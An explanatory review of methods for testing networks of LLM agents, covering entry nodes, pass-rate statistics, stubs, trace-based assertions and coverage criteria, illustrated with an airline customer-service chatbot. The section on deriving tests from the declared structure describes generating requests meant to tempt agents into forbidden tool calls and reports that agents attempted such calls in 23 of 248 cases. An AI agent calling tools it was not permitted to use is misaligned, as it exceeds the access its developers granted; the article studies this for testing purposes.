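# Testing networks of LLM agents: entry nodes, generated test cases and black-box nodes

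## What a network of LLM agents is and why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is an LLM with instructions, and often tools and memory, that also takes actions, such as looking up a record, changing a booking or running code. A multi-agent system is a network of agents that pass work to one another and to tools. Developers want to know whether such a network works before they release it, and many researchers now study how to test one. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agent software and found that testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions.

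### A small network

In March 2025 OpenAI released the Agents SDK, a programming library for building agents. Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, describes an agent here as a model plus a system prompt (its standing instructions) and access to specific tools. One of the library's examples is a chatbot for an airline's customers. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, extracted the chatbot's structure from OpenAI's code and found three agents, two tools, and four connections through which one agent can pass the conversation to another.

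A customer's first message goes to the triage agent, which has no tools and only decides which agent should handle the request. It sends questions about baggage or wifi to a question-answering agent, which can call a lookup tool. It sends requests for a different seat to a seat-booking agent, which asks for a confirmation number and the desired seat and then calls a tool that makes the change. Both agents can return the conversation to the triage agent.

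Each agent and each tool is a *node*. A *tool* here is ordinary software that an agent can call. A *handoff* transfers a task or control from one agent to another. OpenAI's library presents a handoff to the model as another tool. For example, OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a refund agent that appears to the model as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The receiving agent gets the whole conversation so far unless the developer filters it.

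The *entry node* is the agent that first receives a test's input, whether or not users normally start there. Triage is the obvious choice for the airline, but customers do not always enter there. In the code that AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent* reproduces, each new message goes to whichever agent was active last, so a customer's second message may go straight to the seat-booking agent. The *reachable subset* is the entry node and every node that work starting there can reach. In the airline network, this is always the whole network because both specialists can go back to triage. Without those return connections, a test starting at the question-answering agent would reach only that agent and its lookup tool.

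A test that starts at an inner node may lack data that an earlier node would have stored. The seat tool, for example, stops with an error unless the conversation's stored data include a flight number, and only the handoff from triage adds one. A test that starts at the seat-booking agent with empty data will therefore fail at the seat change, although no customer who came through triage would meet that error.

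A *trace* is the recorded sequence of messages, handoffs and tool calls in one run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises developers to look at traces before adjusting prompts. Researchers often call much the same thing a "trajectory". Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures are visible only in trajectories. Ge and colleagues retell a case from the AI company Anthropic, whose research system has a lead agent that sends subagents to search. Users complained that the system missed easily available information. The team could not tell whether poor queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools were the cause until it added tracing.

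A *black-box node* is one whose inputs and outputs, but not inner workings, are visible to a tester. Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat every tool as a black box. Their model of the airline network records which agents may call a tool but not how the tool works. An agent is a black box even to the developer who wrote its prompt, because the developer cannot tell from the underlying model why the agent chose one handoff over another.

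### What conventional testing relies on

Software testers usually work from small pieces to large ones. A unit test checks one function or module alone, an integration test checks several together, and a system test runs the whole program as a user would. To isolate a piece, testers replace its neighbours with *stubs*, stand-ins that return a prepared answer. Every test also needs an *oracle*, a way to decide whether the result is correct. Often the oracle is an expected value, and the test passes if the output equals it. *Coverage* is the share of a listed set of items that the tests have exercised. These items are statements or branches in ordinary code, and can be agents, connections or behaviours in a network.

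Much of ordinary software testing still applies. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide an LLM application into an outer shell of ordinary code, an orchestration layer that assembles prompts and manages handoffs, and the model itself. They argue that unit and integration tests apply to the shell unchanged. Tests of the orchestration layer have the same aims as before but need new measures, such as comparing meanings instead of strings. The model itself needs statistical evaluation.

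The airline's lookup tool belongs to the shell, and an ordinary unit test exposes a fault in it. The version AgentOps reproduces checks the question for the keywords "bag" or "baggage", then "seats" or "plane", then "wifi". The question "Is there wifi on the plane?" contains "plane", so the tool returns the number of seats.

Stubs also carry over. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that replace the model's replies with prepared ones, so that the surrounding code behaves the same way every time, and then check assertions against the trace. A tester could stub the triage agent's model this way to confirm that the handoff to seat booking stores a flight number, but the test would not show whether the real model would have chosen that handoff.

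*Testing Multi-Agent Systems in the LLM Age* (Capsalis, 2025) keeps the unit, integration and system levels of ordinary software testing but changes what each one checks. Unit tests check whether an agent consistently calls the right tool with the right parameters, integration tests check whether a handoff still succeeds after the prompt's tone changes, and system tests check whether agents detect a failed output from another agent or tool. One of the guide's unit checks requires an agent to give the same output for the same prompt, which seems too strict for most agents, since two different lunch plans can both be healthy and under 500 calories. Huo and colleagues make the general point that correctness for an agent often means falling within a range of acceptable outputs.

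### Where the old methods stop working

**The same input gives different outputs.** A language model normally picks the next piece of text (a "token") partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, so in theory its runs should repeat exactly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that turn a model into an agent) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup. Results still varied at temperature 0, because the servers that run the models introduce small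 differences through rounding and the grouping of requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

This experiment measured single agents working on code, not networks. In a network, each agent's input also depends on what the previous agent wrote, so networks are probably no steadier.

**The interfaces are free text.** An ordinary function that expects a number usually fails at once if it receives a word, but nearly any text is a valid message between agents. The airline's question-answering agent writes its own question for the lookup tool. If it passes "wifi", the tool returns the right answer. If it passes the customer's full sentence about wifi on the plane, the tool returns the seat count. If it passes "Wi-Fi availability", no keyword matches and the tool returns an apology. The same customer message can therefore lead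 to three different results with no change in the code. The seat tool is arguably more worrying because it accepts any string as a confirmation number, checks it against nothing, and reports a successful update.

Ma and colleagues add dependence on context to the list of differences. An agent's response can depend on the earlier dialogue and the stored state as much as on the latest message. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that most failures in multi-agent systems do not halt the program, so a tester cannot rely on crashes to reveal them. A person or a program has to judge the meaning of the output, and often the judge is another language model, called an LLM judge.

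**The specification is scattered.** Conventional tests compare behaviour with a statement of what the software should do. Hui and colleagues found that for multi-agent systems this statement is usually loose prose, spread over prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. Their example is ShortsMaker, a video-making application with four agents. Its director agent should generate the video and then end the job, but a configuration setting forbids any agent to speak twice in a row. Each requirement looks reasonable when read alone, but together they prevent the director from ending the job, so the network loops.

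The airline network has the same trait on a smaller scale. A prompt sets the order of the seat-booking questions, while an assertion inside the tool requires a flight number. Nothing covers a customer who has lost the confirmation number, so a tester must decide what should happen before checking that case. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues also point out in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that a prompt both specifies behaviour and changes it. A developer who rewords a requirement to make it clearer also changes the program.

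**A node's code does not show how it will decide.** The triage agent's definition consists of a name, a short description, a few lines of instructions and a list of two handoffs. It has no branch that sends "I'd like to sit by the window" to seat booking; the model makes that choice during the run. One message executes the whole definition, so a single test gives full statement coverage, but the tester learns very little from it. Task success is not much better as a measure, because a network can complete its task without using some of its tools and handoffs, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh note.

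Huo and colleagues report that the field has no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough. Hui and colleagues write that, in practice, developers tend to produce one or two test cases, for the main function only.

The behaviour can also change while the code stays the same. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model without notice. Such changes are a real risk for anyone who uses a model hosted by a provider.

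### What repeated runs can establish

When the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, its result has to be a *pass rate*, the share of repeated runs that succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a pass that holds one time in five as "luck recorded as competence". Its procedure discards runs that failed for reasons outside the agent, such as a dead test environment or exhausted credit, before it computes anything. Dobslaw and colleagues examined six popular open-source testing frameworks and found that none had an explicit mechanism for combining repeated runs of the same input.

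A pass rate from a few runs is only an estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how rough it is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Bhardwaj mainly uses the Wilson interval, which behaves well with few runs. If p is the observed pass rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

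If a network passes 18 of 20 runs, the observed pass rate is 90%, and the interval is 70% to 97%. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to 85% to 93%. Twenty runs are therefore too few to distinguish a network that fails 30% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time.

Testers are most often misled when no run fails. If each run fails independently with probability q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound U on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 and U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, U is close to 3/n unless n is small.

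| Clean runs, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Twenty clean runs therefore allow a failure rate of about 14%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same bound to software that reads financial documents, and reports that a limit of one error in 1,000 requires about 2,995 error-free cases. Medical researchers face this problem when a small trial shows no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, twenty clean runs allow a failure rate of 21%.

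The bound holds only for what the tester sampled. Twenty clean runs of one request for seat 12A bound the failure rate for that request, but not for a customer who changes the subject halfway through. A claim about customers in general needs messages drawn at random from real traffic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation in difficulty between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Repeating each task more often reduces the effect of the inconsistency, but only adding tasks can make the sample of tasks more representative.

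A network that usually passes a test may still be unsuitable for users who need it to work every time. If a test passes with probability p, it passes k times in a row with probability pᵏ, so a 90% pass rate gives five straight successes only 59% of the time. This formula works for a single test but not for an average pass rate over many tests. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the agent's average pass rate was 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 0.5% of them in all five attempts. It actually solved 15.5% in all five, because it solved some tasks almost always and others almost never. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts.

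Comparing two versions of a network takes even more runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the pass rate needs about 100 runs per test scenario, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. That figure is about right if the tester already knows that the old pass rate was 90%. If the tester has to measure both versions, the standard formula gives roughly 214 runs of each. For 50 scenarios at 100 runs each and $5 to $15 a run, Bhardwaj estimates that a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The bill is much smaller with cheaper agents. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, about three cents each.

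Bhardwaj's framework stops repeating a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in those experiments. It also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. That seems the right default for a test with few runs, and many tests that developers now record as passes are actually inconclusive.

Researchers and engineers have four main views of how to test such a network: run parts of it from different entry nodes, derive tests from its declared structure, use generative models to search for failures, or borrow the checks that human organisations use on themselves. They disagree about whether parts that work well separately will work well together, how to tell that a test has passed, and whether anyone can trace a failure to a node whose internal workings are hidden.

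## Testing part of the network at a time, from different entry nodes

The best reason to test a network in parts is probably that it lets a tester run rarely used agents more often. Suppose that 2% of an airline's customers have a request that only one inner agent can handle. If a tester sends 1,000 typical messages through the triage agent, only about 20 will reach that inner agent, and 20 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 14%. If the tester sends 1,000 suitable requests straight to the inner agent and none fail, the upper limit on its failure rate drops to 0.3%.

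Testing a smaller part of the network also leaves fewer possible causes for a failure. If a test starts at the seat-booking agent, never leaves it and fails, triage cannot have caused the failure. If the test starts at triage, the cause might be the routing, the data that the handoff stored, the booking agent or its tool. Changes also require less retesting. A developer who rewords the question-answering agent's prompt doesn't need to repeat tests that stay within seat booking. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* adds that tests from the user's side are slow and hard to automate.

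Tests of the whole network can also miss faults. If triage wrongly sends a seat request to the question-answering agent, that agent may hand it back, and triage may choose correctly the second time. The customer gets the seat and the test passes, so the pass rate doesn't reflect the misrouting.

### The procedure

1. List every agent and tool, and note which other nodes each one can pass work to.
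2. From each node, follow those connections until no new node turns up. This gives the node's reachable subset.
3. Test the end nodes first. These are the nodes that pass work to no other node.
4. Move the entry point one step upstream, to a node whose successors have all done well enough, and test from there.
5. Put a stub in place of anything outside the subset that a run would otherwise touch.

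The first step rarely needs guesswork, because developers usually have to declare the connections. *Agents as tools*, from the IT company Cognizant, explains that in the company's agent framework, Neuro SAN, each agent's description can list the other agents and tools that it may call by name. A short program can use those lists to compute every reachable subset.

A run cannot leave the subset of agents reachable from its entry node, so stubs are needed mainly where the tester has deliberately cut a connection. Upstream agents need no stub, because the test supplies the message they would have sent.

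A 12-agent network has 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 non-empty subsets of agents, but only 12 entry nodes, and so at most 12 reachable subsets. At 100 runs per subset, testing only the reachable ones takes at most 1,200 runs instead of 409,500. Skipping the rest is reasonable because the connections limit which agents can take part once the tester has chosen an entry node.

Testing part of the network at a time reduces the number of configurations but not the number of inputs. Each entry node still needs a range of requests, and choosing requests that exercise every handoff inside the subset is a coverage problem. The subsets also overlap. In a chain of 12 agents, one run from each entry node makes 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 agent calls, as many as six and a half runs of the whole chain. Stubbing the parts that have already done well lowers the cost, but the test then no longer shows how the real parts work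 together.

In 2007 Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham published a close precedent for an older kind of agent, one built from *plans*, which are sequences of steps that start when a certain event occurs. A plan can post events that start other plans, so plans depend on one another much as agents in a network do. Their framework orders the tests with a depth-first search, which follows each chain of dependencies to its end before turning back, and it tests a plan only after everything that the plan depends on. It runs each plan together with its "supporting hierarchy", meaning the events and plans that it needs in order to finish. This is the same idea as the reachable subset, applied inside a single agent.

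A fixed plan that has passed a test will normally pass it again under the same conditions, but an LLM agent may not. If an agent passes 96 runs in 100, its remaining failures will also affect every test that starts further upstream, so the tester has to record its pass rate and allow for it in those tests.

### Loops

The airline network looks like a poor candidate for this method, because its return handoffs let every agent reach every other.

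| Entry node | Reachable subset as built | Reachable subset with the return handoffs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | The tool alone | The tool alone |
| Seat tool | The tool alone | The tool alone |
| Question-answering agent | All five nodes | The agent and the lookup tool |
| Seat-booking agent | All five nodes | The agent and the seat tool |
| Triage agent | All five nodes | All five nodes |

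Zhang and colleagues treat plans that form a loop as a single unit and merge loops that share a plan. Triage forms one loop with the question-answering agent and another with the seat-booking agent. Both loops contain triage, so the rule merges all three agents into one unit and leaves only the two tools to test separately. In a network like this one, using the rule on its own loses most of the benefit of dividing the network.

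Alternatively, the tester can cut the loop by replacing the triage agent with a stub that records the return handoff and ends the run. A test can then ask the seat-booking agent about baggage and pass if the stub receives the conversation. The tester should change only the handoff's target and leave the handoff itself in the list of tools that the model reads, because an agent with no way to hand back a baggage question might try to answer it.

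Tests that cut the loop don't show what happens after the return, so the tester also needs some runs with the loop intact. Zhang and colleagues check whether a loop ever occurs when the program runs and whether it ends. They set a maximum number of rounds in advance and warn the developer if a run exceeds it. The same check works for LLM agents if the tester repeats it and reports the share of runs that exceed the limit. For the airline, a good test would have a customer ask for a window seat, then ask about baggage, then return to the seat request. A limit of ten handoffs would easily allow that conversation and still catch two agents that keep passing a request back and forth.

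### Inputs, stubs and stored data for inner nodes

A tester can write fairly good imitations of the customer messages that triage receives, but it is harder to invent the input to an inner agent, which is whatever the network has produced by that point.

Zhang and colleagues could generate their inputs from the design documents because their variables had types and limits. For a bookshop agent with four variables (stock, price, book title and supplier), they divided each variable's possible values into classes and took one sample from each. This gave 120 combinations, which they reduced to 24 that still covered the interactions between variables.

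Free text has no such limits, but the data stored beside it often does. In the airline example, the flight number may be present or absent, the confirmation number may be right, wrong or missing, and the requested seat may be free or taken. Those values make 12 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

Recorded traces are the best source for the text itself. hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?*, a guide for developers, recommends giving each user request an ID and logging every message with that ID, its source and its position in the sequence. A tester can then start a test by replaying everything the seat-booking agent had received up to a certain point. The airline would also need to log the conversation's stored data, because the flight number is kept there and may not appear in any message.

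Recordings go out of date when someone changes an upstream agent, because the new version will write different messages. They also contain only the requests that reached the inner agent. If triage regularly misroutes "I'd like to sit by the window", the seat-booking agent's recordings will never include that request, which may be one of the harder ones for that agent too.

A tester can avoid the second weakness by starting at triage with a scripted decision. A prepared reply that always chooses seat booking replaces the triage agent's model, while the real code carries out the handoff and a real model runs the seat-booking agent. The misrouted sentence then reaches the agent that should have received it. The handoff also stores the flight number that the seat tool needs.

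Stubs for downstream nodes are easy to write. AgentEnsemble's *Testing Distributed Agent Systems* gives an example from a framework where groups of agents delegate work to other groups over a network. The test replaces a remote group called "kitchen" with a single line of code that always reports a prepared steak. A fixed answer makes the test repeatable, but it is easier to handle than a real agent's answers would be, so it seems wise to prepare several answers for each stub, including an error and a fluent reply to the wrong question.

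AgentEnsemble also lists shared state as a difficulty in testing such networks. Shared state is data that several groups can read and change, so one run can affect the next. For example, the airline's seat tool writes the new seat into the conversation's data. If the next run starts with that data, the agent may reply that the customer already has seat 12A and never call the tool. The runs are then no longer independent, and the formulas for pass rates no longer apply. Each run should start from a fresh copy of a known state.

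### Comparing two entry nodes

Two pass rates from different entry nodes can show roughly where a network loses its runs. The following figures are invented for illustration. Seat changes pass 96 of 100 runs when the test enters at the seat-booking agent, and 78 of 100 when it enters at triage. If g is the share of runs that reach the seat-booking agent in good order, then

0.78 = g × 0.96, so g = 0.78 / 0.96 ≈ 0.81.

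About 19% of the runs that the seat-booking agent would have completed therefore fail in routing or the handoff. A developer who saw only the 78% total might start by rewriting the seat-booking prompt, but even a perfect prompt could raise the total only to about 81%.

The division depends on several assumptions:

- The seat-booking agent does as well after a real handoff as it does in the direct test. In the real network it receives the whole conversation so far, which could help it or distract it.
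- Both sets of runs use the same mix of requests. If the direct tests use recorded inputs, they leave out whatever triage misroutes. The 96% may then be too high, and the loss blamed on routing too large.
- No run succeeds after a wrong turn. When triage misroutes a request and later recovers, the run counts as a pass, so 19% is the loss after such recoveries and the true rate of misrouting could be higher.
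- The same model versions and the same oracle apply to both sets of runs.

Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 runs at each entry node, the usual 95% interval for a ratio of two pass rates gives a loss of between about 9% and 27%. That is enough to conclude that something goes wrong before the seat-booking agent starts work, but not to estimate the loss precisely.

A third measurement would separate routing failures from handoff failures. The tester stubs both specialists and counts how often triage chooses seat booking. If it does so in 90 of 100 runs, the expected pass rate for routing and booking together is 0.90 × 0.96, or about 86%, but the observed rate is 78%. The remaining gap suggests a problem with what triage passes to seat booking, such as a missing flight number or a confusing history, although with so few runs a gap of this size could still be chance.

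Developers at Cognizant draw a similar conclusion from less information. *How to Make Agent Networks Reliable* (2026) describes their tests of a network that answers questions about an airline's policies, with one routing agent in front of several specialists. They ran each test ten times, starting at the routing agent. In their experience, four to seven passes usually meant a routing problem, where the network could produce the right answer but did not always reach the right specialist. Fewer than three passes usually meant a fault in the documents, the tools or the test's own criteria, and eight or more meant that a prompt was too loose.

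This rule helps in deciding where to look first, but ten runs are too few to sort tests so finely. Seven passes out of ten are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. A specialist that fails half the time would also produce five passes in ten, even with no routing problem. Sending the same questions directly to the specialist would show whether the specialist or the routing causes the failures.

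Routing was a real problem in that network, however. The routing agent chose between specialists from their descriptions, and the baggage specialist was described only as handling baggage-related queries. The developers replaced this with a list of what the specialist covered, such as size limits and fees, and what it did not, such as problems with bags after a flight. Cognizant reports that routing improved immediately. After this and many other changes to the prompts, one model passed 20 or 21 of the 21 tests, up from between 5 and 9. A pass required ten successes out of ten. Cognizant, which sells such systems, does not report how much each change contributed.

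### Structural testing with traces and scripted replies

The scripted decision at triage is an example of a more general technique. In January 2026, engineers at the carmaker BMW and at Amazon Web Services published the most developed account of it in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. They use "structural" in its older software engineering sense, for tests that check how a program works inside as well as what it returns. Their method has three parts.

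The first is the trace, which covers one user message and the agent's response. It consists of *spans*, each recording a single operation such as reading from memory, calling the model or using a tool. A conversation ID links the traces of successive messages. The engineers record all this with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for monitoring software.

The second is a *mock*, a stub that takes the model's place. It can return prepared tool calls as well as text, and it answers immediately and costs nothing. A tester can switch from prepared replies to the real model partway through a conversation.

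The third is an *assertion*, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. It applies to the trace. In one test, a customer says that their phone number has changed. The test asserts that the agent called the customer lookup tool and that it called the data update tool with the new number. Because the test doesn't check the wording of the answer, it works in German or Chinese once someone has translated the customer's message.

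The engineers arrange such tests in the *test pyramid*, a common scheme with many lightweight unit tests at the bottom, integration tests in the middle and a few resource-intensive tests of the complete product at the top. They count each agent as one unit, so tests of handoffs between agents belong in the middle. They run each layer only if every test in the layer below has passed.

That rule suits tests with prepared replies, which give the same result every time, but not tests that call a real model. If a layer contains 50 tests of the second kind and each passes 98% of the time, all 50 will pass in only 36% of attempts, so the rule would block most releases even when nothing had changed. Requiring a minimum pass rate for each test would work better.

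The paper's first case study is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one test, the greeting and vehicle check use prepared replies. The customer then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model takes over. The test asserts that the agent looked up the vehicle's status, listed the available appointments and booked a particular one.

These assertions test different things. The tester had scripted the status check, so that assertion confirms only that the surrounding code and the tool work. The real model chose to list the appointments and book one, so those assertions test its decisions. Readers of a report of passed tests from such a toolkit need to know which kind each one was. The engineers also warn that a test of how parts interact reveals little if the tester has mocked all of them.

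The tests reached 96% coverage of this assistant's statements and branches. This includes only ordinary code, 136 statements in all, and not the choices the model makes.

The second case study is an agent that helps engineers find the cause of failures in cloud services. One test checks that the agent studies the system's architecture before it reads the error logs, because several services produce similar errors and an agent that starts with the logs may follow a false lead. Another test simulates an incident with stubbed tool outputs that indicate a missing firewall rule, and checks whether the agent identifies the problem. Without the stubs, the engineers would have had to set up a test account and break it on purpose.

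Developers can also use this method when a customer reports that the agent did the wrong thing. They take the input from the recorded trace, write a test that fails in the same way, and change the agent until the test passes.

There is little evidence so far that these techniques improve agents. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* reports that developers found the causes of failures faster and reused tests across projects, but it gives no measurements and no comparison with a team that worked without such tests, a limitation it acknowledges. Each of its two case studies involves a single agent and its tools, so neither tests a handoff between agents. The published code is written for Amazon's Bedrock service and needs some adaptation to work elsewhere. The techniques carry over to networks fairly easily, since a handoff is one more event in a trace.

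### Research from before language models

Researchers had studied software agents for decades before language models. The older agents mostly followed rules, and Capsalis gives the example of warehouse robots that coordinate the movement of packages. These older agents already posed some of today's testing problems, because they ran in parallel, exchanged messages, and could learn between two runs of the same test and so behave differently the second time.

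Nguyen (2008), in *Testing Techniques for Software Agents*, sorted the research of the time into five levels:

- *unit*, for the plans, goals and code inside an agent
- *agent*, for one complete agent
- *integration*, for groups of agents and their messages
- *system*, for the whole network in its intended environment
- *acceptance*, for the whole network with the customer taking part

Most of the earlier work concerned single agents and their integration, and Nguyen knew of none that dealt explicitly with acceptance testing. The engineers from BMW and Amazon found that testing of LLM agents now concentrates on acceptance, and that few of the available tools test at lower levels. One reason may be that an LLM agent has no separate plans or goals that a tester could run on their own, which leaves only its tools and memory to test at the lowest level.

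Early versions of several of today's techniques appeared in this period. Nguyen describes a 2006 framework by Coelho and colleagues in which each hand-written "mock agent" played one role in conversation with the agent under test. Ekinci and colleagues (2008) divided each test into a step that sets up the right conditions, the goal under test and a step that checks the result. This is also a sound way to handle stored data in an LLM network. Nguyen warns that mock agents and monitors can change how the tested agents behave. An agent may also work correctly alone but fail among others. The reverse can happen too, as with the airline's seat-booking agent.

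*An approach for isolated testing of self-organization algorithms* (Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues, 2018) has the most careful measurements from this tradition. The researchers studied software that sorts power plants into groups, so that each group can meet its share of electricity demand. Several mechanisms in such a system correct one another, so one can hide a fault in another, which the researchers call error masking. To avoid it, they tested one grouping algorithm at a time and simulated everything around it. All the test sequences in a set began from the same state. The simulated weather and prices changed with probabilities that a tester can estimate from recorded data, much as a tester of LLM agents can draw inputs from traces.

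They planted nine faults in two algorithms, one of them in two setups, and ran 7,000 test sequences. Their framework found every fault, but isolation alone did not prevent masking. For one of the algorithms, none of the planted faults showed in the final grouping. The framework caught them only because it also checked the grouping the algorithm proposed, before the power plants adopted it. If a proposal left out two plants, for example, they stayed in their old group, and the final result could look correct.

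About 98% of the test sequences missed one fault, which was in an operation the algorithm rarely used. The researchers then fixed the number of groups in advance, which all but forced the algorithm to use operations of that kind. In roughly the same number of tests, the fault produced about 23 times as many errors, and the share of sequences that missed it fell to 70%. Entering a network at a seldom-used agent should help for the same reason. Eberhardinger and colleagues ran all their tests on isolated algorithms, so their figures support choosing the starting point well and checking intermediate results, but don't measure how much isolation itself adds. For the airline, checking intermediate results would mean examining each handoff that triage makes, even when the customer ends up in the right seat.

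## Deriving tests from the network's declared structure

After choosing an entry node, a tester still has to decide which requests to send and when to stop. One option is to stop once the tests have exercised everything the developer declared: every agent, every tool each agent is allowed or forbidden to use, and every handoff.

Developers' own tests appear to fall well short of this. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied the test suites of ten popular open-source agent systems, half of them multi-agent. They sampled 700 decision points in the ordinary code that acts on a model's output. Of the 98 that control orchestration (roughly, which agent or step comes next), the existing tests covered every outcome at only 14 and never reached another 62.

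### The coordination graph and its four criteria

Kahani and Bagherzadeh worked out this view in detail in May 2026. Their program imports a network's source code, reads off what the developer declared and stores it as a *coordination graph*. In slightly simplified notation,

G = (A, T, P, F, H),

where A is the set of agents, T the set of tools, P the set of permitted agent–tool pairs, F the set of forbidden agent–tool pairs, and H the set of handoffs, each an ordered pair of agents. No pair can be both permitted and forbidden. An agent counts only if work can reach it from the network's usual entry agent.

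Each agent, permitted pair, forbidden pair and handoff is an *obligation*, something that at least one test has to exercise. This gives four coverage criteria:

- *Agent coverage*: every agent appears in at least one trace.
- *Permitted-tool coverage*: for every permitted pair, the agent calls the tool in at least one trace.
- *Forbidden-tool coverage*: for every forbidden pair, at least one trace contains explicit evidence that the prohibition came into play, such as an attempted call, a blocked call or a recorded refusal. The mere absence of a call does not count.
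- *Handoff coverage*: every handoff occurs in at least one trace.

For a test suite X and a set of obligations O, the formula for coverage is

Cov(X, O) = |{o ∈ O : at least one test x ∈ X exercises o}| / |O|.

If O is empty, coverage is 1. The airline network has 13 obligations.

| Criterion | Obligations in the airline network | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Triage, question-answering, seat-booking | 3 |
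| Permitted tools | Question-answering agent with the lookup tool; seat-booking agent with the seat tool | 2 |
| Forbidden tools | Triage with either tool; question-answering agent with the seat tool; seat-booking agent with the lookup tool | 4 |
| Handoffs | From triage to each specialist and back | 4 |

Suppose a customer asks for seat 12A, triage hands the conversation to the seat-booking agent, and that agent changes the seat. The task succeeds, but the test exercises only two agents, one permitted tool and one handoff, which together make up 4 of the 13 obligations.

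In all ten networks that Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied, the permitted and forbidden pairs together cover every combination of agent and tool. Nobody seems to have written out most of the prohibitions, and "forbidden" apparently means any tool missing from an agent's list. The number of obligations is then |A| + |A| × |T| + |H|. For the largest network, with 12 agents, 12 tools and 11 handoffs, that is 12 + 144 + 11 = 167, of which 132 are prohibitions. Testing every prohibition with equal effort seems wasteful, because an airline would care if its question-answering agent could change seats, but probably not if its seat-booking agent looked up wifi information.

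### From an obligation to a test

The graph determines what the tests must cover, and a language model writes the requests. The procedure is a loop:

1. The program picks an obligation, such as the handoff from triage to seat booking.
2. The model writes a user's request that should bring it about. Its instructions depend on the criterion. For a permitted tool, the request should call for what the tool does. For a forbidden tool, it should tempt the agent to overstep.
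3. The program runs the network on this request, with stubs in place of the tools.
4. The program searches the trace for the required event and scores the request 1 if it finds the event and 0 if it doesn't. A request that names the agent or tool outright scores 0 without a run.
5. After a 0, the model sees what happened and writes a new request. The loop stops at the first success. After five failures, the program reports the obligation as unmet.

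A fixed rule checks the trace, so the model cannot satisfy an obligation just by writing something plausible. The program also merges some obligations. If a request makes an agent use a tool, the agent must have run, so one test covers both obligations.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh illustrate the loop with a network in which one assistant should hand the conversation to a Spanish-speaking assistant when the user prefers Spanish. In the first request, written in Spanish, the user asked for help translating a paragraph into Spanish, and the original assistant answered in Spanish instead of handing off. In the second, the user asked for an explanation in Spanish and, if needed, a transfer to someone fluent, but the assistant answered in English. In the third, the user said they were more comfortable in Spanish, and the assistant again replied in Spanish without a handoff. In the fourth, the user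 asked for a summary in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish. The assistant made the handoff, and the loop stopped.

The coverage report lists this handoff as exercised. A developer would probably learn more from the failures, because at least two of the failed requests came from users who seemed to prefer Spanish and never reached the Spanish assistant. The stopping rule also biases the results towards success. If suitable requests trigger a handoff one time in five, five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of triggering it at least once. A tester who finds a working request should run it many more times and report its pass rate beside the coverage.

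### Results from ten networks

All ten networks use OpenAI's library. Some are OpenAI's own examples and others come from public projects, and most are demonstrations or research projects. Together they have 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 obligations, of which 248 are prohibitions. The same small model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote the requests and ran the agents. Newer models may route requests differently. Each evaluation ran only once, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between runs.

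Kahani and Bagherzadeh sort nine of the networks by shape when they discuss permitted tools. The table below uses the same groups for handoffs and forbidden calls.

| Shape of the network | Permitted tool links used | Handoffs made | Forbidden calls attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permitted tool at most one handoff from the entry agent (4 networks) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| A coordinator with several specialists (3 networks) | 19 of 23 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 186 |
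| Longer routes, or handoffs recorded as tools (2 networks) | 15 of 29 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Not assigned to a group (1 network) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 36 |
| Total | 45 of 65 | 31 of 41 | 23 of 248 |

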